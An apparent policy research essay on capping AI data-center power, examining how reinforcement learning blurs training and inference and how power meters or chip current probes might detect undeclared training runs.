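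Company figures don't show how much inference already goes into research done by AI models. Anthropic's own figures give a share of at least 66% for research, training and internal use, but they don't separate Claude's research work from ordinary training and experiments.

People who work on verification have also begun to take inference seriously. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but expect that international rules may eventually have to cover inference. They say that monitoring all copies of a deployed model is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because the verifier has to know about all inference. Baker and colleagues include rules that would allow a developer to deploy a powerful model widely only after its risks had been tested. A power cap is much cruder than either approach, but it limits the number of copies without anyone having to find out what they are doing.

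The protection a limit on total power gives depends on how many copies of a model the dangerous activity needs. On the estimate above, 1,000 copies need less than 4 MW. If that many copies of a very capable model can carry out a serious cyberattack, no plausible cap on data centers will prevent it. Testing models before deployment and keeping their weights secure would do far more to prevent such an attack.

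Automated research is a better case for the cap, because its speed should depend more on scale. But research also needs computing for experiments, so doubling the number of copies of the model may not double the rate of progress. The operator can also make room for research copies by turning customers away, as it can for a training run, so the cap might limit automated research only after users had lost much of their share of the computing.

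### The boundary with ordinary cloud computing

A cap on AI data centers creates a new dispute over which work counts as AI. Data centers also store files, host websites and process bank payments, and many companies do this work on the same campus as their AI work. Let O be the power used for this ordinary work. If the cap covers only T + I, an operator can declare some of its AI work as O and gain the same advantage it would get from declaring training as inference under a training limit.

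The government could close this gap by capping T + I + O, the power of all data centers. Operators would again gain nothing by mislabeling their workloads. But the cap would also cover computing for hospital records and payroll, which would make the objection that it restricts the wrong things much stronger.

Defining AI load by the hardware is more promising. Scher and Thiergart suggest designating certain chips as AI chips, as US export controls already do. All power going to those chips would count toward the cap, whatever they were doing. A scientist who used them for weather simulation would use up some of the allowance, much as an SS-11 missile in the wrong kind of silo used up some of the Soviet allowance.

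SALT II granted exemptions in a comparable way. An airplane of a heavy-bomber type didn't count if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not perform a bomber's mission. The Soviet Union was using 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, and the treaty gave it six months after entry into force to add such features to them. A cloud provider could likewise get an exemption for a hall by showing inspectors that it contained no AI chips.

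This boundary should be much easier to police than the one between training and inference. An operator can change a workload by changing software, but to add chips it has to carry them into a building. Inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to see whether they move. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if governments granted access. Nvidia's 72-chip racks are also conspicuous because they need more than seven times the 20 kW that Senator Sanders's bill uses as a sign of an AI data center.

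Operators and chip makers would still look for gaps. A manufacturer could design a chip that falls just outside the definition, so officials would need to revise it regularly. An operator could also spread its chips over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest collection that could join others in a large training run. If these were H100s, they would draw about 7 MW, well below the 20 MW in the Sanders bill. A cap that exempted small sites to spare ordinary businesses would therefore have to count all of an operator's sites together.

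### Undeclared sites

Even if a limit on total power leaves an operator nothing to gain from false labels, the operator could still evade it by hiding a data center. Wenger may be right that satellites would find gigawatt sites, but a determined state would have no reason to build one. On the H100 arithmetic, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 81,000 chips drawing about 114 MW for a year. A state could divide these among 17 sites of 5,000 chips. Training across distant sites would be somewhat less efficient, but each site would draw about as much power as many ordinary data centers.

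Specialists in verification trust satellites less. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart say that covert data centers may be difficult to detect. They would rather track the chips, because few companies can make them and the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. In the example, inspectors might easily overlook 17 unremarkable buildings but would have a better chance of noticing that 81,000 chips had left the factory and never arrived at a declared site. Chips that a country bought before tracking began would be harder to account for.

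For this reason, a power cap can't rely on power measurements alone. It also needs a register of chips, which Wenger includes in his plan. The register doesn't have to record what each chip computes, so the verifier still doesn't need to see code or weights. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These require little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

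Hidden sites are probably harder to police than the boundary with cloud computing but easier than a training label. The evidence for this ranking is limited. Scher and Thiergart based their judgments on the literature and discussions with experts, and Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews. Neither team tested its methods against a state that was trying to cheat. Hidden sites also give little reason to prefer a limit on total power to a limit on training, because a secret data center would defeat both equally well.

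A power cap may give more operators a motive to hide capacity. Every extra megawatt is valuable to a company under a tight cap, even if it only serves users and would have nothing to hide under a training limit. Commercial inference is hard to keep secret, though, because it needs customers, network connections and invoices. A secret state project to train a model, or to run thousands of copies for research, needs none of these except perhaps a network between its sites.

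## How reinforcement learning mixes training with inference

Training and inference are fairly easy to tell apart in pre-training, where nearly all the computing goes into adjusting the weights. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes this harder because generating rollouts is inference done for training. How much harder depends on how much of an RL run is spent generating rollouts and how much of frontier training is RL.

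### One step of a run

Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe an RL run in unusual detail. They work at Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models across many computers. Their model has 106 billion weights and uses about 12 billion of them on each token. Each step of the run had four parts:

1. **Generation.** The software picked 256 tasks and the model attempted each one 16 times, which makes 4,096 rollouts of up to about 65,000 tokens each. This is inference.
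2. **Scoring.** For programming tasks, a checker ran the model's code against up to 15 tests. For math, a program compared the answer with the known one, and a small second model rechecked answers marked wrong. Running tests is ordinary computing, while the second model's check is inference.
3. **Weight update.** The training chips processed the rollouts, worked out how each weight should change, and changed it. Only this part is training in the narrow sense.
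4. **Synchronization.** The training chips sent the new weights to the generating chips for the next rollouts. This is mostly data transfer.

Training adjusts the weights by comparing the scores of different attempts at the same task. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an attempt with score r gets an "advantage" of (r − m) ÷ s, where m is the average score of all attempts at the task and s is their standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and success scores 1 and failure 0, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update then makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that the model learns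 nothing from such a group, even though the group still uses its full share of computing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an RL run draws 500 MW and generation takes 80% of it. A regulator who counts only weight updates as training would record 100 MW. Under the 300 MW training limit in the earlier example, an operator with enough power could enlarge this run to 1,500 MW without making a false declaration, because the updates would draw only 300 MW.

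Whether a run stays under a 300 MW cap on training power at any moment also depends on how the operator assigns the chips. If the same 500 MW of chips alternate between generating samples and updating the model, updates draw 500 MW for a fifth of the time and break the cap. If each job has its own chips, updates draw a steady 100 MW and comply.

### How much of a run is generation

Researchers who build RL software often start by timing its phases, mostly on models much smaller than frontier models. Gholipour and colleagues found that rollouts took about half of each step when answers were fairly short, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least about half for a very small model. *EfficientRollout* (2026), *SRT* (2026), *SortedRL* (2026) and *RollPacker* (2025) report around two thirds. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports the highest shares, for models that write very long answers.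 The Qwen models in the table are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Source | Model and setup | Share taken by rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | workload based on real user traffic, first 60 steps | 49% of time; 58% with longer reasoning |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights, four Nvidia A40 chips | at least 50% of time |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights, first 20 steps | 58–71% of time, 64% on average |
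| *SRT* | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights, average of four algorithms | 65% of time |
| *RollPacker* | 14 billion weights, answers up to 16,000 tokens | about 70% of time, according to the survey |
| *SortedRL* | answers up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70% of computing resources |
| Senghaas and colleagues | 106 billion weights, 480 Nvidia H200 chips | 73% of chips |
| *History Rhymes* | answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% of time for a math model, 84% for a code model |

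Differences in answer length explain much of the spread. In *History Rhymes*, the share rose above 95% when answers could reach 32,000 tokens or more. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but it can train on all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The share may therefore rise, as *SortedRL* predicts, when developers train agents on tasks with many steps.

The INTELLECT-3 figure is probably the most useful because it comes from a full training run on a fairly large model. Prime Intellect assigned 44 groups of eight chips to generation and 16 groups to training because that split gave the best throughput. Most of the other papers propose ways to speed up rollouts, so their authors had some reason to choose workloads with slow rollouts. If their methods succeed, generation's share of the time will fall. For example, if generation takes 80% of a run's time, doubling its speed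 would reduce its share to 67%.

A phase's share of time also differs somewhat from its share of electricity, because many chips sit partly idle while the last few rollouts finish. These chips still draw power, but less than busy ones. In one *EfficientRollout* test with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, 99% of the rollouts finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds, so the chips spent three quarters of that phase working on fewer than 1% of the rollouts.

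Generation makes up a smaller share of the run if a rule counts FLOP instead of chip time. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so if the operator trains on every token, generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. It can still take 80% of the chips' time if the generating chips do arithmetic at about a twelfth of the rate of the training chips. In that case, a regulator who counted only weight updates would miss about a quarter of the run when measuring FLOP and four fifths when measuring chip time. But if the operator discards three quarters of the rollouts before training, generation makes up 57% of the arithmetic.

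### Rollouts made far from the training cluster

In synchronous RL, the update waits for the last rollout to finish, and generation then waits for the update. Asynchronous RL removes much of this waiting by letting the generating chips continue with the old weights while the training chips compute new ones. Some rollouts then come from a slightly outdated model, so the software has to correct for the difference or discard the oldest rollouts.

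In the INTELLECT-3 run, the chips generating rollouts switched to new weights in the middle of a rollout, so a single rollout could contain text from several versions of the model. The software discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions. Each step took about 25 minutes, and would have taken more than twice as long without the switching.

Chips that don't have to wait for each other can be far apart. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Prime Intellect project, used RL to improve an existing 32-billion-weight model with help from outside contributors around the world. Trusted central machines updated the weights and sent each new version through relay servers over ordinary internet connections. The contributors downloaded it, generated rollouts and sent them back. They could use consumer graphics cards, and together they supplied most of the computing.

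Moving the weights of a much larger model looks manageable. A trillion weights at two bytes each are 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 27 minutes, roughly as long as one INTELLECT-3 step. The operator may not need to send all the weights. Gholipour and colleagues list a system called AReaL-DTE that exploits the fact that fewer than 2% of them change in each step. It made transfers between clusters about 20 times faster in tests, though on models of only 8 and 30 billion weights.

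The chips that generate rollouts can also serve customers. Gholipour and colleagues describe ROSE, a system that borrows idle serving chips for rollouts, and RLBoost, which uses spare capacity that the owner can take back at any time. An operator could serve users during the day and generate rollouts at night in the same hall.

A power cap on each site would do little to restrain such a run, because the operator could add more sites to generate rollouts. A national cap would cover every site in the country, but not rollouts generated abroad.

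A training limit that covered only weight updates would still constrain RL somewhat, because the central cluster still needs fast links and rollouts are useless for RL without the updates. If updates take a fifth of a run's power, a government that wants to hold RL runs to 300 MW can limit the updates to 60 MW. But the operator controls the ratio. It can generate more rollouts and train only on the most informative ones, as some methods in the survey do, so that 60 MW of updates supports a run well above 300 MW. The benefit of adding rollouts presumably diminishes, which would limit how far an operator took this.

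### RL's share of frontier training

This matters less if RL is only a small part of training. RL was a small part for OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), but its share may have grown quickly since. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, xAI (now SpaceXAI) reportedly used about as much computing for RL as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. Ord puts the RL part at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, but his source is a commentary from July 2025, so the figure is secondhand and more than a year old.

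More recent evidence is weaker. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that AI labs were "laser focused on scaling compute for RL". *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a May article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, says that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed using more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the underlying model. The article concludes that the same is true at frontier labs in general, but one programming model is not enough to establish that. None of these figures describes the leading models of autumn 2026.

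If Grok 4's two stages did use equal FLOP, RL would have needed more chip time because it uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for RL, though their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%. At 25% for pre-training and 10% for RL, RL would take 71% of the total chip time. If rollouts took 80% of that, they would account for 57% of the model's total training chip time. This calculation is rough because its inputs are uncertain, but it suggests that inference could already take up more than half of the chip time in a frontier training run.

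### Data that one model writes for another

A rollout usually affects the weights within hours, but model-generated text, which developers call synthetic data, can also enter training months later and somewhere else. Before the RL stage, Senghaas and colleagues trained their model on more than 200 billion tokens of example answers, including reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had generated. Inference on another company's model produced those examples. A verifier watching the chips running that inference couldn't have known which later models would be trained on the output.

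Distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger or larger one, creates a similar problem even for an honest operator. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. These exchanges ran on Anthropic's chips as answers to a customer, but MiniMax used them as training data.

Ord describes how a developer could repeat this process with its own models. It would let a model spend extra computing on each problem, train a new model to reach the same answers without it, and then start again with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. The program searched through possible moves, calling the model thousands of times, and training taught the model to predict the results. Within 72 hours, it won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee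 Sedol. Most of the computing in such a scheme is presumably inference. Ord thinks it is unclear whether this would work for language models, and said in October 2025 that no lab had visibly succeeded with it yet.

### Longer reasoning at the time of use

Inference can also improve a model's results without changing any weights. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better when they write more. Ord set out what this means for regulation in February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Drawing on earlier research, he estimates that using ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as using three to ten times more computing for pre-training. This gives him a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

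effective training = pre-training + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual inference would perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Its training compute would still be well below the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP that existing rules use. Ord accepts that the gains often level off and are largest for problems with checkable answers.

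He argues that adding this inference to the threshold would cause a different problem, because the total would depend on how people used the model, and regulators would have to govern uses rather than objects. His essay described longer reasoning as "breaking" the compute-threshold strategy. The October report says only that it will "complicate" the strategy, and argues that thresholds are still useful because the most capable models will probably continue to need a lot of training.

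Longer reasoning strengthens the case for a cap on total power. By the earlier estimate, a 100 MW hall could run 28,000 copies of a trillion-weight model. If each task needed 10,000 times the usual computation, the hall could handle only about three tasks at once. That would rule out wide use, but it might be enough for someone with a few very important problems.

Ord later argued that RL improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so its benefits come at a high cost per use. In its reply, Epoch AI largely agrees about the longer outputs but doubts that the cost will stay high. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of one set of hard math problems. That December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at around a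 third of the cost.

Distillation is one reason for the decline. Once an expensive model can solve a problem through long reasoning, developers can train a cheaper model to imitate that reasoning. Some of the inference that a training limit misses today may therefore supply training data later. Epoch AI cautions that cheaper models tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured decline may be steeper than the real one. It also questions Ord's estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times more RL to match the benefit of 100 times more inference, because he read it from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis.

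### Counting rollouts as training

A law can define rollouts as training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ord takes that total to include inference during training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research service, proposes counting all computation that contributes directly to weight updates, with specific exclusions. Rollouts fit that description well. Under such a definition, the 500 MW run in the example would count in full.

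The word "directly" would still cause disputes. When all 16 attempts at a task fail, GRPO gets no training signal from them, and an operator could argue that they contributed to no update. The law could avoid this by counting every output that the operator generates for possible use in training. Synthetic data is harder to deal with. If ten developers train on the same DeepSeek-R1 answers, the law has to attribute the original computing in full to each of them, divide it between them, or ignore it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data, self-play and longer reasoning have blurred the stages of development.

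Under a broad definition, the operator has to lie to exploit the gap, by declaring rollouts as answers to customers. The verifier then has to show that a particular piece of inference was not a customer's query, and can't do so from the computation alone. With the same weights and the same prompt, a chip does essentially the same arithmetic for a customer as for a training run. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to be able to confirm that a declared model produced a declared output, but that doesn't show who the output was for. INTELLECT-3's rollouts ran on the standard kind of server used for customers, with added commands for loading new weights and resetting them.

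The pattern of requests might reveal the purpose of the work. Gholipour and colleagues explain that an RL system has a whole batch of tasks at the start of each step and often returns to the same tasks, whereas customers choose when to send their requests. An RL system may also send the same question 16 times at once, which few customers do. But companies also run repeated tests on finished models, which can look similar, and an operator trying to hide rollouts could spread the copies across sites and mix them with real traffic. It could even use real customers' questions as training tasks. Staff and internal documents might reveal the purpose more reliably, if the verifier had access to them.

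Tracking where outputs go would give firmer evidence. A customer's answer leaves the data center, while a rollout goes to a scoring program and then to the training chips. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that would intercept data moving between chips, and such a device might detect rollouts on their way to the training chips. It could show that an output went into training but couldn't rule out later use. The operator can send an answer to a customer and keep a copy for training next month, or set up a company that poses as a customer and passes the answers back.

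Frequent weight changes are probably the best sign of an RL run. The INTELLECT-3 servers received new weights about every 25 minutes, far more often than a company normally replaces the model its customers use. Jaghouar and colleagues showed how to check which weights produced a rollout. In their system, each contributor's machine recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted machine with the same weights could check these fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the contributor generated the text. Recording them slowed generation by about 1%.

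This check was designed for a developer who distrusts its contributors. Under a training limit, the verifier would distrust the developer, and would need access to the developer's weights or a secure machine that could hold them without revealing them. The operator could also avoid frequent weight changes by generating a large stock of rollouts with one version of the model and training on them later, though RL would be less efficient because the rollouts would soon be out of date. Ordinary distillation and synthetic data generation don't require any weight changes on the generating chips, so the check would miss them.

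A government could instead make the operator prove that its inference was for customers, and count everything else as training. Customers could confirm electronically that they had received their answers, without showing the verifier the contents. Fake customers would remain a problem, as would answers the operator had copied. The operator's own use of its models, for programming or research, would count as training because no customer could confirm it. At Anthropic, which spends most of its compute budget on research, training and internal use, much of the computing would be subject to the limit whether or not it changed any weights.

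## Whether a power meter can tell training from inference

Customer receipts and records of weight changes depend on systems that the operator runs, but a power meter need not. A verifier enforcing a power cap would already have a meter at every site, and with the right kind, the verifier could learn more than whether the site stays under its cap.

A power cap restricts only the level of power. But power also varies within each second, and this variation depends heavily on what the chips are doing. A fast enough power meter can therefore sometimes tell training from inference, even though a cap can't.

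The level of power draw is a poor guide to whether a data hall is training, even though training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that an operator can't avoid the extra energy that training requires. That is true for a given number of tokens, but a verifier can't tell from a power meter how many tokens the hall has processed. A hall that processes three times as many input tokens from users can use as much energy as one that trains.

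Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training AI workloads on an Nvidia H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte moved from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. They concluded that a detector has to look at how a chip's activity changes over time.

### The rhythm of a training run

In synchronous training, each chip processes its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before any of them starts the next step. The chips draw more power while they compute than while they communicate. Because thousands of chips do this at the same time, the hall's power draw rises and falls with each step.

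In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use a model of this pattern that Ko and Zhu developed in 2025 to study its effects on the electricity grid. The cycle repeats about once a second. Computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by around 30% during communication.

Suppose the 100 MW hall uses 70 MW for AI and a steady 30 MW for everything else. If computing takes 65% of each cycle, the meter reading swings between about 108 MW and 85 MW every second, around an average of 100 MW. A hall serving users could have the same average without the regular swing.

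Serving has no such common rhythm because users send requests at different times. At every step, the software adds new requests to a chip's workload and removes finished ones. Reading a prompt (prefill) causes a short burst of intense computing. Writing the answer token by token (decoding) puts more strain on memory and usually draws less power. With many users, the prefill bursts mostly come at irregular times.

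Measurements on real chips fit this description. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings, includes fine-tuning runs, in which a developer trains an existing model further. In these runs, a short, high-power forward pass alternates with a longer, more variable backward pass, and power drops at regular intervals when the software saves the model. In the recordings of continuous serving, power swings repeatedly between prefill and decoding, but there are no large periodic drops.

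A slow meter averages out the training rhythm. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the size of a regular swing of f cycles per second by |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|. At one cycle per second, a half-second average keeps about 64% of the swing. A one-second average removes it entirely, because every reading covers exactly one high phase and one low phase. A one-minute average leaves less than 1% of it. Electricity companies commonly bill large customers on 15-minute averages, which are adequate for checking a cap but too long to show this rhythm.

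*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) similarly warns engineers who plan data centers that aggregate figures may hide large, rapid changes in power. In one test, the power draw of 16 servers training an image generator swung between about 12 and 48 kW, partly because training alternated with evaluation of the model.

### Finding the rhythm at the facility meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could detect a large training run from a single meter for a whole site. They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated five-minute power traces. In half of them, one large training run took 90% of the AI power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. In the other half, inference replaced the large run and the smaller runs stayed.

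The main difficulty is that the rhythm of a training run's power draw drifts. An overheating chip or a congested network link slows every step of the run, because all the other chips wait for it. A detector that looks for one fixed frequency can therefore miss an ordinary training run.

Kimpson and colleagues solved this with a method that engineers use in sonar and physicists use to search for gravitational waves. The software divides the five minutes into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

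score = (total contrast along the path − total penalty for changes of frequency) ÷ number of frames

The contrast is the logarithm of the signal's strength at the chosen frequency, relative to the median across the band in the same frame. The penalty is one for each 0.0625 cycles per second that the chosen frequency changes between frames. A training run gets a high score because its rhythm stays strong and its frequency changes slowly. Inference can also produce strong fluctuations, but they don't stay near one slowly changing frequency.

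The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the traces without a large training run would exceed it. At that threshold, the method detected every training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% when it was very large. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when there was no drift, but only 23% when the drift was moderate.

The meter needs to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%, and with one-second averaging it fell to 32%. Two readings per second are enough only because fast rhythms then appear in the data as slower ones, which the software can still find. If the meter filters out fast fluctuations to prevent this, it needs about 3.4 readings per second.

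These requirements are modest compared with those of the other methods below. But the power equipment between the chips and the meter must also let the rhythm through. In the simulations, detection fell to between 45% and 63% when that equipment almost completely suppressed fluctuations near one cycle per second.

Batteries could remove the signal altogether. A data center might install them, or other power smoothing, simply to meet grid operators' demands for smoother loads. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the verifier's meter between the batteries and the chips.

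With a false alarm rate of 1%, a site that only served users would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tried combining the evidence over a whole day, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. False alarms might be more frequent at a real site, because something that causes one, such as a recurring background job, could cause many more.

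The simulated inference is probably the weakest part of the study. Ko and Zhu's training model draws on published measurements, although they couldn't test it quantitatively against real facilities because the data are proprietary. They provided no inference model, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote one based on published accounts of how serving software works, but haven't compared it with measured power.

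### Measurements closer to the chip

Rahman and Tajdari worked with real hardware, but they measured much more than power. Once a second, they read nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which cover power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, how busy the chip is, and data moving between the chip and the rest of the server. None of the counters reveals a model's weights or training data.

The 1,404 runs covered nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to the B200 data-center chip. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy using features from 30-second windows of the power recordings. When trained on eight of the chip models, it also worked well on undisguised workloads on the ninth.

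The results show that one reading per second can be enough when a verifier has several signals from each chip, but Kimpson and colleagues' results suggest that a one-second power meter for a whole hall wouldn't work. The operator's own software normally reads the counters, and Rahman and Tajdari say that a verifier would need tamper-resistant hardware and authenticated data to rely on them.

Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms in a large data center. The classifier labeled 3.06% of windows without training as training. The 100 MW hall in the earlier H100 example has about 71,000 chips. If all of them were serving users and the errors were spread evenly, the classifier would wrongly flag about 2,200 chips at any moment. A verifier could reduce this number by waiting for repeated alarms or combining evidence from many chips, but the study didn't test either method across a hall.

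Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the operator's software. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings per second. The probe responds only to changes in the current, so it can't measure the steady level that a power cap mainly relies on.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only about 38,000 readings per second.

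At this level, the useful sign of training is a change in the current, rather than the one-second rhythm of a whole hall. After the backward pass, the chip updates the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't have. Memory speed limits this step, so the current becomes quieter for a moment and its fluctuations change.

The 97% figure comes from tests that left out much of what a serving hall does. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained only prefill, with no decoding, and they tested only one chip, running models with 4 to 21 billion weights. A classifier that performs well on these recordings might perform quite differently on other workloads, chips or model sizes.

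Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to his own recordings from an H200. One classifier had learned only from ordinary workloads, and the other had also learned from disguised training. The first misclassified 2.4% of his prefill recordings as training, while the second misclassified all of them. A verifier could not have known in advance which of these results a classifier would give.

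### Checking the work against a declaration

In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares what a chip will do, the verifier records the current while the chip does it, and software later raises an alarm if the current looks different. The method isn't designed to recognize training, so the software doesn't need examples of every prohibited workload.

He recorded one H200 for 23.4 hours. The declared work was decoding, prefill and idling. The software reduced each five-second window to 25 features that don't depend on the size of the current, and measured how unusual their combination was for the declared work. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual.

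In the main test, Kimpson placed episodes of training lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he could score, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

But almost all of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The test day included less than half an hour of declared decoding and no declared prefill, so the false alarm rate for a busy serving hall is very uncertain. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce about 8,000 alarms an hour across 71,000 chips. The model was also tiny by frontier standards, at 168 million weights.

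With this approach, much of the difficulty is in getting the reference recording right. If the verifier forgets to record a declared workload, the mistake is usually obvious. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. But if the operator corrupts the recording by including training, the monitor can classify training as normal and raise no alarm.

An honest mistake can also make the monitor fail silently. The software learns what normal work looks like from one set of recordings and sets the alarm threshold using another. In one test, the second set included idling but the first did not. The threshold rose to accommodate the idling, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on declared work.

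A verifier can guard against this by running a job it knows to be training. During development, the working monitor flagged every window of such a job, while the faulty one flagged 0.17% of them. Kimpson warns that a monitor can pass this test and still miss training that looks more like the declared work. Inspectors would also need to supervise the original recordings and repeat them over several days. In a small check, a monitor using a reference from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of decoding on other days.

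The verifier's reference for the current pattern would be hard to maintain in a commercial data center, where operators introduce new models and change their software often. They may also adjust the chips simply to save electricity. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, cut chip energy use by up to 28% in some RL runs by lowering clock speeds, with almost no loss of throughput. Such a change would probably also alter the current pattern, and the verifier might need to make a new reference.

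### Other loads that look like training

Even an excellent detector of the training rhythm doesn't detect training itself. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with five simulated loads that didn't train a model:

- a program that does all the work of training but discards the change to the weights
- a program that calculates how the weights should change without changing them
- a non-AI calculation that repeats in a similar cycle
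- a power controller that switches regularly between two levels
- inference with a regular rise and fall in requests

The verifier had three classifiers. Two combined several measures of the rhythm, and the third used the shape of the power trace. For all five loads, each classifier labeled at least 97% of the traces as training. The classifiers had separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, so the errors didn't come from their being weak in general.

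The result partly follows from how the researchers built the test. In their simulation, the program that discards its weight changes has exactly the same power trace as real training, so no detector could separate the two. But the same problem occurs on real hardware, where Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of a run that discarded its weight changes, just as it did for actual training.

An innocent operator's ordinary work might have a regular cycle that resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues give the examples of servers that only process prompts under a steady load and large batches of tests on a finished model. Such accidental resemblance is a more practical concern than deliberate imitation, because a company trying to hide training has little reason to run a program that imitates it.

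A chip's own power management can also make its power draw fluctuate rhythmically. Measurements on a single Nvidia A100 showed such a fluctuation at 0.31–0.45 cycles per second. It should matter less in a large hall because the chips' controllers aren't synchronized. The combined fluctuation from N independent controllers grows roughly with √N, while the fluctuation from a synchronized training run grows with N. With 10,000 chips, the controllers' fluctuation is therefore about 100 times weaker relative to training's than it is on one chip.

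A verifier could keep a list of known harmless rhythms at each site, as physicists do for their gravitational-wave detectors. The verifier would need access to the hardware and would have to update the list regularly. They would also need a procedure for unexplained signals, since an alarm gives inspectors a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a violation.

### What hiding a run costs

Deliberate concealment made detection harder in some tests. In the facility study, the most effective forms of concealment increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93–267%. Kimpson and colleagues measured this increase by training a model of only 30 million weights, so it could be quite different for a frontier model.

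If the same percentages applied to the 300 MW training run in the earlier examples, the operator would need about 580 to 1,100 MW to conceal the run and still finish it in the same time. An operator with a 1 GW cap might not have enough power for this, and would in any case have much less left for its users. It could instead let the run take longer, as it could under any power cap.

This gives defenders of a cap a new argument. A cap limits the extra power an operator can use to hide training, even though it doesn't make training visible. The argument holds only if hiding training still takes a lot of extra power at frontier scale and no other method of avoiding detection takes less. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a method needing less power may exist.

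### Reinforcement learning and other gaps

The most important gap in this research is reinforcement learning (RL). None of the four detection studies tested RL rollouts. Generating rollouts is inference, so the chips that do it may not show the main signs of training that these studies found.

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning version, generating rollouts, which is inference, took 87% of the energy in the training stages specific to that version. The power levels they report could also mislead a verifier. Chips generating rollouts drew about 600 watts each, by their estimate, while chips updating the weights, which is training in the narrow sense, drew only 130–220 watts. The chips updating the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting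 for rollouts.

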